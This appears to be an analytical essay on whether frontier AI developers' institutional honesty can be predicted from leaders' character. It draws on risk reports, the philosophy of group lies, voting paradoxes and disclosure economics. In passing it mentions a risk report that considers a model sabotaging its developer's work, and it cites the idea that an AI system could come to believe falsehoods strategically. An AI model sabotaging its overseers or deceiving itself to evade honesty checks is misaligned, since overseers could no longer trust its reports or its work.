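# Can an AI developer's institutional honesty be predicted from individual character?

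## What it means to predict a company's honesty from its people

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each knows far more about its own models than outsiders do, including how the models performed on tests of dangerous abilities and what staff already use them for. Governments, customers and the public have to decide how much to believe what the companies tell them, and many people decide by looking at who is in charge. They trust a company if its chief executive seems honest, but not if former colleagues call the chief executive a liar.

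Predicting a company's honesty from its people means inferring something about an organisation from the character of individuals. Institutional honesty is an organisation's settled tendency to say what it has good reason to believe, to avoid misleading statements, and to correct or announce changes to what it has said. A company might have or lack this tendency for reasons that have little to do with any one person in it, such as legal penalties, who reviews its drafts, or how close a competitor is. This raises the question of how much knowing the people helps.

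Outsiders would not need to predict a company's honesty if they could check its claims themselves. They probably know least about the models that companies use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list things they think developers should reveal, such as how long these models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Policymakers and the public can see little of this now. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them somewhat more information. Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims.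 The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that there is no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If ARI is right, the state can act on a false statement once it learns of one, but must still take much of what companies say on trust.

### The statements at stake

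A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish one and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

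A system card is the report on tests, abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, arguing for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), opens its analysis with the possibility that a model might sabotage the company's work. A new edition appears every three to six months, and the August one ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

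Companies also make statements to narrower audiences. They answer legislators' questions. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office takes issue with Anthropic's written answers about incidents in its model testing, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Companies also make promises to staff, for instance about how much computing power a safety team will get or whether employees may speak publicly about risks. Investors get securities filings, and in one from early November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from outside evidence that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

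### Five ways to fail

"Dishonest" covers several kinds of conduct, and a person's character may bear on one of them and hardly at all on another.

Lying is asserting what one believes to be false in order to deceive. Philosophers dispute whether a group can lie in its own right or only through its members. In a hypothetical case, a system card reports that outside biologists tested a model, but the people who wrote the card know that none did. To establish a lie, an outsider needs evidence of what the company believed at the time, which is usually the hardest evidence to get.

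It is much easier to mislead with true statements. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, where the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The figure matters because Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace. In the company's defence, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section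 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence may be a fairly mild case of misleading with a true statement, since it would leave readers surer than the company was.

Withholding means keeping back information that would change the audience's view. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which makes this very different from concealing a bad result. SB 53 similarly lets a developer redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details from the documents it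 must publish, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. Withholding is dishonest when it leaves a false impression, and the risk is greatest when the audience doesn't know that anything is missing.

A company breaks a promise when it fails to keep a commitment that is still in force. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of doing this. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once it posed high cybersecurity risk. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in its safety report for the model. Vague commitments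 are harder to break, so a company may have few proven breaches just because it words its commitments loosely.

Finally, a developer can change a promise without saying so. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from 2020–2024 rates. A later version dropped the number, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" the capability levels. Zhu, who found the change by comparing the two texts, infers nothing about motive, since the people who write such announcements may just be more interested in what they have added than in what they have dropped. Whatever the motive, anyone relying on the announcement would not learn that the number was gone.

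### Honest, accurate, candid

A company can be honest and still be wrong. In 2026 Anthropic revisited its February risk report and raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the original "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", referring to the systems on which contractors chat with models and judge the answers. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, remarked that it is uncommon for one safety report to correct an earlier one. Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic disbelieved its rating in February, and publishing the correction is what an honest company should do when it finds such an error.

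Sincerity isn't quite enough, though. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honest AI systems, which assert only what they believe, from truthful ones, which assert only what is true. If a system gains from saying something false and is tested only on whether it believes what it says, it has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". The same could happen in a company. If nobody commissions the test that might come out badly, the chief executive can sincerely tell a legislative committee that there is no evidence of danger. A judge of personal character would find nothing wrong, even though the institution has arranged not to know. That is why the definition above requires good reason to believe. SB 53 similarly exempts a statement from its ban on materially false or misleading statements only if the developer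 made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

Candour goes further than honesty because it requires volunteering relevant information, even when it is unfavourable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the August edition with candour because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it had no duty to reveal, some of it alarming. He gave this credit on the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That is hard to verify from outside, since a reader can count the embarrassing facts in a report but not the ones left out. A company that discloses ten small failures so that readers won't suspect it of hiding a large one looks, for a while, exactly like a candid company.

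### Whose character?

A character trait is a stable disposition to act in a certain way across different situations. An honest person tells the truth to friends, on an expenses form and to a regulator, even when doing so harms their own interests. Outsiders usually see an executive only in interviews, hearings and the occasional dispute with a colleague, so they have to guess how the executive behaves in other situations.

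Anyone predicting a company's honesty from its people also has to decide whose traits to consider. The chief executive speaks for the company and can often decide whether it publishes an unflattering result. Knowing the chief executive well should help most with statements that person makes or personally approves, and least with a technical appendix that person has never read. Predictions based on the chief executive's character also become outdated when that person resigns.

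A prediction can also be based on the leadership group, which includes the heads of research, policy, legal affairs and communications. Together they draft the frameworks and approve the wording of the system cards. The group's average honesty may matter less than whether any member would object when a colleague wants to word a sentence misleadingly, and whether the objector has any say over the document. A prediction based on the group should still hold if any one member leaves.

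The average employee's character gives a third prediction, mostly about how information moves within the company. If staff are honest and unafraid, bad news is more likely to reach the people who write the reports, and a false statement is less likely to stay hidden. But in a company of thousands, a handful of people may write most of a risk report. Each team can also describe its own work accurately while nobody checks the summary that combines their accounts.

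These predictions can differ. An honest chief executive with timid staff may issue sincere statements based on bad information, while a dishonest one with outspoken staff is likely to issue misleading statements that are later exposed.

### What a prediction has to do

Predicting a company's honesty from its people means using evidence about them, available before the company acts, to forecast its conduct more accurately than the base rate would. The base rate is how common an outcome is across all cases. If, say, 80 of every 100 developers report their risks honestly (an invented figure), someone who knows nothing about anyone's character can call every developer honest and be right 80 times out of 100. A prediction based on character has to be right more often than that.

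Because the evidence must come before the conduct it predicts, many judgements made in hindsight don't count. After a scandal, people remember that the founder was always evasive, but they drew no conclusion from this beforehand, and there may be equally evasive founders whose companies never had a scandal. In a fair test, the observer would write down a dated judgement of the leaders and the specific conduct it predicts, such as publishing a complete list of changes with the next revision of the framework.

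How much a piece of evidence should change the observer's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the organisation is honest than if it is not. Suppose the observer starts out 80% confident that a developer is honest, and former colleagues praise the chief executive's honesty at 60% of honest developers and 30% of dishonest ones. The ratio is 2, so praise doubles the odds that the developer is honest from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the probability to 89%. If colleagues are generous or still own shares, they might also praise the chief executive at half of the dishonest developers. The ratio would then be 1.2 and the probability 83%, only slightly above the initial 80%.

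The likelihood ratio concerns the company, but the praise is about a person. If honest people run 70% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones, then knowing for certain that a chief executive is honest has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17, and raises the probability that the developer is honest from 80% to 82%. Praise from colleagues is only imperfect evidence of the chief executive's honesty, so in this example it would raise the probability by less, unless the colleagues also knew something about the company. How well a chief executive's honesty predicts the company's depends on how strongly the two are correlated, which better information about the person does not change.

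Individual character may predict institutional honesty because it causes it. A truthful chief executive refuses to sign a misleading report and promotes people who bring bad news, and others in the company pick up the habit. Or character may only indicate institutional honesty. For example, a careful board might pick an honest chief executive and also pay for outside audits, and the audits keep the company honest. An indicator is enough for an observer who only wants to know whom to believe. Statistical studies of executives mostly measure associations, so they may be useful to that observer even where they can't separate cause from indicator. But a board that hopes to make its company honest by replacing the chief executive needs character to be a cause.

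Indicators can be faked, which matters for AI developers in particular because so many people are watching their leaders. Once a company learns that outsiders reward the appearance of an honest chief executive, it can create that appearance without the audits. Character may also predict little even when it is a cause of company honesty. If every developer faces strong enough competition, differences in character may have little effect on what the companies publish, even though each leader's honesty does some good. And some of what individuals contribute doesn't come from character. Evans and colleagues observe that personal liability helps restrain lying and fraud by companies, and an employee who cares little about truth may still refuse to sign a false statement if the penalty would be personal.

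## Philosophical arguments on whether an honest organisation needs honest people

The simplest reason for judging a company by its people is the view that a company's honesty is nothing more than the honesty of enough of its members. Philosophers call such views summative. If a summative view is right, predicting a company's honesty from character mainly requires getting to know enough of its people.

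Miranda Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, argues against the summative view, on which a group's traits are the sum of its members' traits. She says a group can have a trait that its members lack, and lack one that they all have. She borrows an example from Reza Lahroodi, in which every member of a church committee is open-minded about gay rights, but they become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because they want to seem loyal to the church's position and fear how powerful people outside the committee would react. Fricker concedes that a defender of the summative view could reply that the members really are closed-minded during meetings, however out of character that is, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of theirs. This may be a sound defence of the view, but it doesn't help an outsider who knows the members only from other settings to predict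 what the committee will decide.

She thinks a different case is more decisive. The committee members of an amateur dramatics society all live near the town hall and resent the society for taking up the parking places every Thursday evening. Privately, none of them would mind if it closed, but as committee members they work wholeheartedly for its survival because they have committed themselves to doing so. Honesty can depend on roles in the same way. A safety tester who pads expense claims may still be scrupulous about test results, and a lawyer who never lies at home may think they owe it to the client to find the most flattering wording that is not strictly false.

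### Honesty by joint commitment

Fricker bases her own account on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. People make a joint commitment when each openly expresses willingness to pursue something together and all of them know it. Anyone who then drops out owes the others an explanation. In Fricker's example, a research team agrees to run its experiments once more to be sure. If one member moves on to something else instead, the others are entitled to ask why. According to Fricker, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good motive, or to a good end by way of a good method, and the group then reliably achieves its aim.

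Fricker lists honesty among the virtues in which performance matters more than motive. Her model for these is a night watch of four soldiers who each look in a different direction. Together they are vigilant, even though each may be doing it only because of training. Similarly, a developer could have one person check every claim in a system card against the test logs and another look for results that the card leaves out. If this reliably kept false and misleading claims out of the card, the team would be honest in Fricker's sense even if neither person especially loved truth.

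Not everyone has to share the commitment fully, either. Fricker calls members who merely go along with it "passengers". She allows that a committee made up entirely of passengers can have a virtue, provided that the institution around it has effective procedures and the committee reliably gets the right result. If a group includes "stowaways", who don't even go along, the virtue belongs only to the rest of the group. So Fricker doesn't require people of honest character, but she does require people who accept honest practice as part of the job. She also denies that procedures could be virtuous by themselves, since they do nothing until people carry them out.

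Lahroodi objected to accounts of this kind on the grounds that a joint commitment has to be common knowledge, whereas people can have a virtue without knowing it. Fricker replies that members need to know what they have committed to, but not that it is virtuous or that they are good at it. *Collective Virtue* argues more broadly that writers on the subject have taken results from neighbouring debates for granted. Its main example is Fricker, who relies on Gilbert's arguments about group belief. The complaint has some force, because a committee can adopt an official view just by agreeing to, but it can't become reliable that way. Fricker does, however, add reliability as a separate condition. Other philosophers hold that a rescue team's courage is nothing more than the courage its members show as rescuers. If the same is true of honesty, a company's honesty is just its people's honesty at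 work, which outsiders rarely see.

### When a company lies

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, approaches the problem by defining when a group lies. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes her definition: a group lies to someone if it states something to them that it believes is false, and intends to deceive them about it by stating it. Applying this definition requires knowing what it takes for a group to believe something.

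One popular view is that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as the group's position. In *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, Lackey gives the example of a philosophy department choosing a graduate student. The members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified candidate, although each privately thinks only that she is the one the administration is most likely to approve. The department then defends this position and recruits her, so it seems natural to say that the department believes she is the most qualified.

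But the same answer gives the wrong result for a tobacco company. In Lackey's lightly fictionalised version of Philip Morris, all the directors believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer, but because of the money at stake they agree on an official position that it is neither very addictive nor harmful. If agreeing on a position were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so would not be lying. Lackey considers this a decisive objection. On her own account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) believe it and their grounds, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. This account correctly implies that Philip Morris is lying. The case is easy for anyone who judges companies by their people, though, because every director knowingly approves a falsehood.

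Spokespeople complicate the question because people can authorise someone else to speak for them but not to believe for them. Lackey therefore treats group statements differently from group beliefs. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes the consequence that groups can "lie when no member lies". Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a journalist asking a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is still safe if someone crushes it. The spokesperson doesn't know but says yes, guessing that the company thinks so. Confidential tests have convinced almost all the directors that a crushed pill is unsafe. The company has said something it doesn't believe, but on many accounts of group intention it hasn't lied, because the directors didn't know about the statement.

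Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson ignorant and the directors out of the way. On those accounts the company still hasn't lied, although one dishonest person has used many honest ones to deceive the public. Lackey could call it a lie if she allowed a group to intend what hardly any of its members intend. Hyska argues that this would conflict with Lackey's reason for treating statements and beliefs differently, since people can't authorise anyone to intend for them, just as they can't authorise anyone to believe for them.

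Hormio goes further than Lackey and counts some sincere statements by leaders as group lies. In 2019 the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, which conflicted with what the agency's scientists had written for years. Hormio also describes a fictional oil company whose directors sincerely regard climate science as a socialist ploy. They advertise that the science is unreliable, even though their own scientists have told them it is sound. Hormio argues that a group with expertise speaks honestly only if it has formed its position in good faith on the best available evidence and can give a coherent reason for any conflict between its statement and its experts' findings. "Lie" may be too strong for directors who believe their own advertisement, but the company has still asserted something it had no good reason to believe,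 and the directors' sincerity does not make up for that.

Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, denies that the tobacco company in Lackey's example lies. On this view, the company has either formed a belief against its own evidence or refused to take in evidence that its members have, and people can blame it in both cases. But this would also let a board avoid ever lying by passing a resolution that accepts the claims in each press release before publishing it. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account of group statements can't distinguish lying from misleading. That distinction matters for AI developers because a system card can mislead its readers without containing a false sentence.

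Liam Kofi Bright, replying to Lackey at a 2020 conference, doubted that sincerity was the right thing to look for. In the online discussion on the University of Kent's page for the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, he described a group that has set up its reasoning to produce bad results. Anansi, the trickster of folklore, then makes the members sincerely believe those results. They are now sincere, but their way of forming beliefs is as bad as before, and Bright wanted regulators to judge how the group forms its beliefs. Bill Wringe, who moderated the discussion, suggested that conduct can reveal what a company believes. Philip Morris looked for evidence to confuse the debate, which makes sense only if it thought smoking was harmful. Lackey answered that very good liars behave just like believers. She is probably right about the best liars, but a large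 company has to behave like a believer in its budgets, research plans and lobbying all at once.

### Three honest people and a release committee

In the cases so far, a company's statement differed from its members' beliefs because someone was deceitful, biased or badly informed. The two can also differ when everyone is honest, well informed and logical. Suppose a developer asks a committee of three to decide whether to publish the sentence "This model is adequately tested and safeguarded." The committee members' opinions are as follows.

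| | Adequately tested? | Adequately safeguarded? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court case with the same pattern, which they take from legal scholars. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. A majority answers yes to each question, but only one judge answers yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. This is called the discursive dilemma. The release committee publishes the sentence if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. The members and their opinions are the same either way, so however much an outsider knew about A, B and C, they couldn't predict the committee's statement without knowing whether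 it votes on the premises or the conclusion.

Suppose the model must also meet a third requirement, adequate monitoring, and each of the three members thinks only one requirement is unmet, a different one for each member. A two-to-one majority then thinks each requirement is met, so the committee could announce that the model meets all three even though no member believes it does.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their proof covers any procedure that accepts every combination of individually rational opinions, gives each member equal weight, and treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same result. No such procedure can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group therefore has to drop at least one of these requirements. It can let a chair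 decide, give the premises priority, or talk until opinions line up. It can also demand a larger majority. With *k* propositions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes rules out contradictions. The release committee votes on three propositions, so it would need more than two thirds, which means all three members. It would then endorse neither premise, and neither the conclusion nor its denial, so it would have nothing to publish.

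Suppose the committee votes on the premises and publishes the sentence. C believes it and isn't lying. A and B think it is false, and either of them would be lying if they personally assured a regulator that it was true. Signing as a committee member may not be lying if the signature certifies only that the committee followed its procedure. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* describes a jury that returns a verdict of innocence that no juror believes, because the jurors have heard hearsay evidence against the defendant. It would be odd to call them liars, because the public knows that a verdict rests only on evidence the court admits. Readers of a system card don't have a similar understanding of how a release committee reaches its conclusions.

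Whether the committee itself lies depends on what it believes. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out a premise-based theory of group belief. Under this theory, a group believes a conclusion if its members all know that the conclusion is true exactly when certain premises are, their own opinions are consistent with this, and a majority believes each premise. The release committee meets these conditions, so under this theory it believes what it publishes and is not lying.

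On Lackey's account, the committee probably believes the opposite. Two of the three members think the conclusion is false. A thinks the safeguards are inadequate, B thinks the tests are, and both could be right. If so, the committee has stated something it believes to be false, and whether it lied depends on whether it intended to deceive. If the members think that voting on premises is the best way to reach a view, they have not tried to deceive anyone, and the committee has not lied. If they noticed that only C accepts the conclusion, and kept quiet about it so that the sentence would reassure regulators, the committee lied, and everyone who went along with this shares the blame, including C.

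Lackey rejects the premise-based theory because a group could change its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that a group can't do this if its charter fixes the rule. A developer that announces beforehand how its committee will decide therefore has a better claim to sincerity than one that picks a method after seeing its members' opinions. But the sentence would still mislead, since most readers would assume the people who approved it thought it was true. The developer could prevent this by adding that two of the three members found the testing adequate, two found the safeguards adequate, and only one found both adequate.

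All this assumes that members say what they think. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that they often have reason not to. If A wants to stop the release, A can vote that the tests are inadequate while believing they are fine. The committee then rejects the testing by two to one and publishes nothing. A's dishonesty prevented a misleading public statement, but it also produced a finding about the tests that A knows to be wrong. Moen argues that no voting procedure can ensure that members always do best by voting truthfully, and concludes that we should understand groups by studying their members rather than by treating groups as agents. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, also gives group agency "individualistic" foundations, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. Moen's point also concerns what members want and how they can get it, which depends on the voting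 rule as well as on their character.

### How honest staff produce a misleading report

Most company statements come from drafts that many people work on, rather than from a vote, and this gives honest people another way to mislead. Suppose two teams contribute to a system card. One spends two days checking whether an early version of the model gives dangerous help with biology, and accurately reports that it found no sign of this in the time available. The other tests the safeguards on the final version and also reports accurately. Each team signs off its own section.

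A manager then combines the reports and writes that "testing found no sign of dangerous help", mentioning the two days and the early version only in an appendix. An editor who finds the sentence weak changes it to "testing shows that the model does not give dangerous help". The chief executive asks whether every team has signed off, is truthfully told that they have, and approves the card. The evaluators never see the new sentence, and nobody has the job of comparing it with their report. The editor was careless, but no one set out to deceive.

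Several light edits can together remove most of a draft's caveats. If a draft starts with ten and each of four editors cuts a fifth of those remaining as too minor to mention, about four caveats are left (10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1).

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar mechanism, structural secrecy, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In Zhu's summary, specialisation routinely prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the total of the organisation's deviations. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that engineers at the booster manufacturer had opposed launching in the cold. Officials can sincerely call a launch safe if the objections never reach them.

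Decoupling looks like structural secrecy from outside but works differently. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson, argued that organisations keep up a formal structure for outsiders while their daily practice differs from it. A developer might announce that it releases no model without its safety committee's approval. The committee meets and keeps minutes, but by then the product team has promised customers a date and nobody expects the committee to refuse. The company gets credit for having the committee without delaying the release. Zhu argues that structural secrecy should leave gaps in what a company reports without favouring good news over bad, while decoupling should make unfavourable changes harder to see than favourable ones. Framework revisions make it possible to test these predictions.

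An individual's honesty probably makes more difference where practice is decoupled from official procedure, because someone usually knows about the difference and could say so. With structural secrecy, nobody may know enough to confess, and it is also harder to say that the company lied. Hormio counts specialists' knowledge as the company's if it is attached to the relevant roles and lines of communication, as it was when the oil company's scientists reported to the board. If the facts are in five reports that nobody has put together, negligence seems a fairer charge than lying, unless someone deliberately kept the reports apart.

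### Honest statements from self-interested people

Procedures can also make a group behave better than its members. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all thoroughly prejudiced, but whose opposing prejudices balance so that the debate as a whole is neutral. She compares it to the contest between prosecution and defence. A developer could arrange something similar without either side needing to care about the truth for its own sake. It could pay one team for getting models released and another for every exaggeration it finds in the draft system card, and publish only what both teams accept.

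Fricker wouldn't call this honesty, because a virtue has to be the reason for the good conduct, and here the good result is only a by-product of opposing interests. That distinction needn't matter to an outsider who just wants to know whether to believe the card, but it does matter whether the balance will last. If the release team gains control of the other team's budget, the statements will get worse even though the people are as self-interested as before. Fricker's appointments committee of passengers should be more stable, since its members accept the aim even if they wouldn't have pursued it on their own.

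Procedures are also less effective when the people who must follow them reject their purpose. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, argues that measures against racial inequality in the United States have met so much resistance partly because many white people don't share the motivation behind them. Christman adds that structural measures often fail or backfire unless individuals at least accept their values. Similarly, staff who regard disclosure rules as a nuisance can fill in every box without telling the reviewer anything useful.

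### From honest leaders to an honest company

It is now possible to set out the argument that an honest company follows from honest leaders, and to see where it can fail.

1. The company's leaders are honest people.
2. People who are honest in general are also honest when they act for the company.
3. What the leaders believe about the company's models reflects what its staff have found.
4. What the company publishes reflects what its leaders believe.
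5. Therefore the company says what it has good reason to believe, and does not mislead.

None of the cases above casts doubt on the first premise, which depends on evidence about particular people. The church committee and the dramatics society count against the assumption that honest people stay honest in their roles. A defender can reply that this is less of a worry with leaders, who have less reason than a junior employee to fear their colleagues' disapproval. The defender can add that observers should look at how leaders behave at work anyway. But leaders also have to worry about powerful outsiders, such as investors and large customers.

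Structural secrecy and Hormio's oil company both cast doubt on the idea that leaders believe what their staff have found. The defender's best reply is that an honest leader wants to know. Such a leader can promote people who bring bad news, read some of the original test reports, and appoint someone to compare them with the final text. This is a good reply, but the leader would need curiosity and competence as well as truthfulness, and someone can be scrupulously truthful without being curious about what might be wrong.

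Hyska's spokesperson, the release committee, the softened drafts and decoupling show how a company can tell the public something its leaders don't believe or have never considered. Leaders can do a good deal to prevent this, because they usually choose the procedures. They can have the committee vote on the exact sentence it will publish, or publish the votes alongside the sentence. List and Pettit's theorem means every procedure has drawbacks, but leaders can choose one that sometimes delays or prevents a statement rather than one that produces misleading statements.

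Procedures can keep self-interested people honest. This counts against the reverse inference, which outsiders also like to make, that a company with dishonest leaders is itself dishonest. It is not an objection to any of the four premises. Evidence that a chief executive lies is still a reason for concern, especially if they can override the procedures.

All these replies rely on the leaders' power to choose the procedures, the staff and the incentives. This makes the argument more plausible, but the defender now claims only that honest leaders tend to build companies that report honestly, not that a company is honest because its leaders are. If so, outsiders learn less from the leaders' character when they can inspect the procedures directly, and most when the procedures are hidden or easy to change. Honest leaders also need time to have this effect. A chief executive who took over last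 year may still be working with a predecessor's managers and pay schemes, and replacing them can take longer than the few months between risk reports.

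## Economic models of when firms disclose and when they conceal

Economists usually explain what a company discloses by what it stands to gain or lose. Many of their models assume that everyone is selfish, so character doesn't explain any honest reporting in them. Adding a few honest people to these models gives an idea of how much difference honesty makes.

### Why selfish firms may publish bad news

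Suppose every developer has tested its model and has a safety score, with scores spread evenly from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest). A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one, because anyone can check a published score. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Customers know that every developer has a score, and they pay more for a model they think is safer.

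If nobody published, customers would assume that each developer had the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would do better to publish. Once they have, the unpublished scores run from 0 to 50 and average 25, so every developer above 25 has a reason to publish too. The average unpublished score then falls to 12.5, and this continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. This is called unravelling. Developers needn't go through the rounds one by one, since they can work out in advance what customers will assume about them if they don't publish.

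Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who truthfully says that there are at least six must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best to tell them everything. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism" and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

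The developer in this example publishes its score of 10 so that customers won't assume it scored zero. Honest and dishonest leaders would both publish, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer learns nothing about character from publication. In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because sellers who can't lie already disclose everything.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

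Real developers don't disclose everything. One possible reason is that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has a result to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In one of them, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for those with nothing to report.

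To see how far this goes, put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the probability that a developer has a result. Suppose developers with a result publish it only if it is above some cut-off *t*. Two kinds of developer are then silent. A share 1 − *p* have no result, and their models would score 1/2 on average. A share *p·t* have a result below the cut-off, and these average *t*/2. A developer whose score is exactly *t* gains as much from silence as from publishing, so *t* must equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

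*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p·t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p·t*]

If half of developers have a result (*p* = 0.5), this simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers conceal results below about 41 on the original scale. About 71% of all developers are silent, including the 21% who are concealing a result.

Now suppose that half of the developers with a result have honest leaders who always publish it. Only the other half, a quarter of all developers, might conceal one. The share without a result is still 0.5, but 0.25 replaces *p* in the two terms on the right that contain *t*:

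*t* = [0.25 + 0.25*t*²/2] / [0.5 + 0.25*t*]

This gives *t*² + 4*t* − 2 = 0, and *t* rises to about 0.45. The remaining developers now conceal more than before. Because honest developers publish their bad results, a silent developer is more likely to have no result, so developers with scores between 41 and 45, who would previously have published, can now hide theirs. Honest leaders still reduce the share of developers hiding a result from 21% to 11%, although it would have fallen slightly further if the others hadn't started concealing more.

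The example also shows how much an outsider gains from knowing a particular leader's character. Without that knowledge, the outsider's best estimate of the score after silence is about 45. If everyone knows that the leader always publishes, silence means there is no result, and the best estimate is 50. If everyone knows that the leader conceals whenever that helps, the estimate is 41. It would usually be more useful to know whether the developer had run the test. With a calculating leader and a 90% chance that a result exists, the cut-off for publishing falls to 24, and if a result certainly exists, the leader publishes every score.

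The calculating developer also has a reason to test in secret. If it doesn't test, customers treat its model as a 41. If it tests secretly, it can publish a result above 41 and hide one below it, and customers will on average treat the model as a 59. But this assumes that a hidden result can't hurt the developer. A developer that expects a court to obtain its records may prefer not to run the test.

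### Do people distrust silence?

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher it was. In theory, senders should reveal every number from 2 upwards, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

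In fact, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld. Senders who expected generous guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Much of the concealment was therefore probably a sensible response to trusting receivers. If a receiver responds to silence by guessing 3, the average of all the numbers, a sender with a 2 does better by withholding it.

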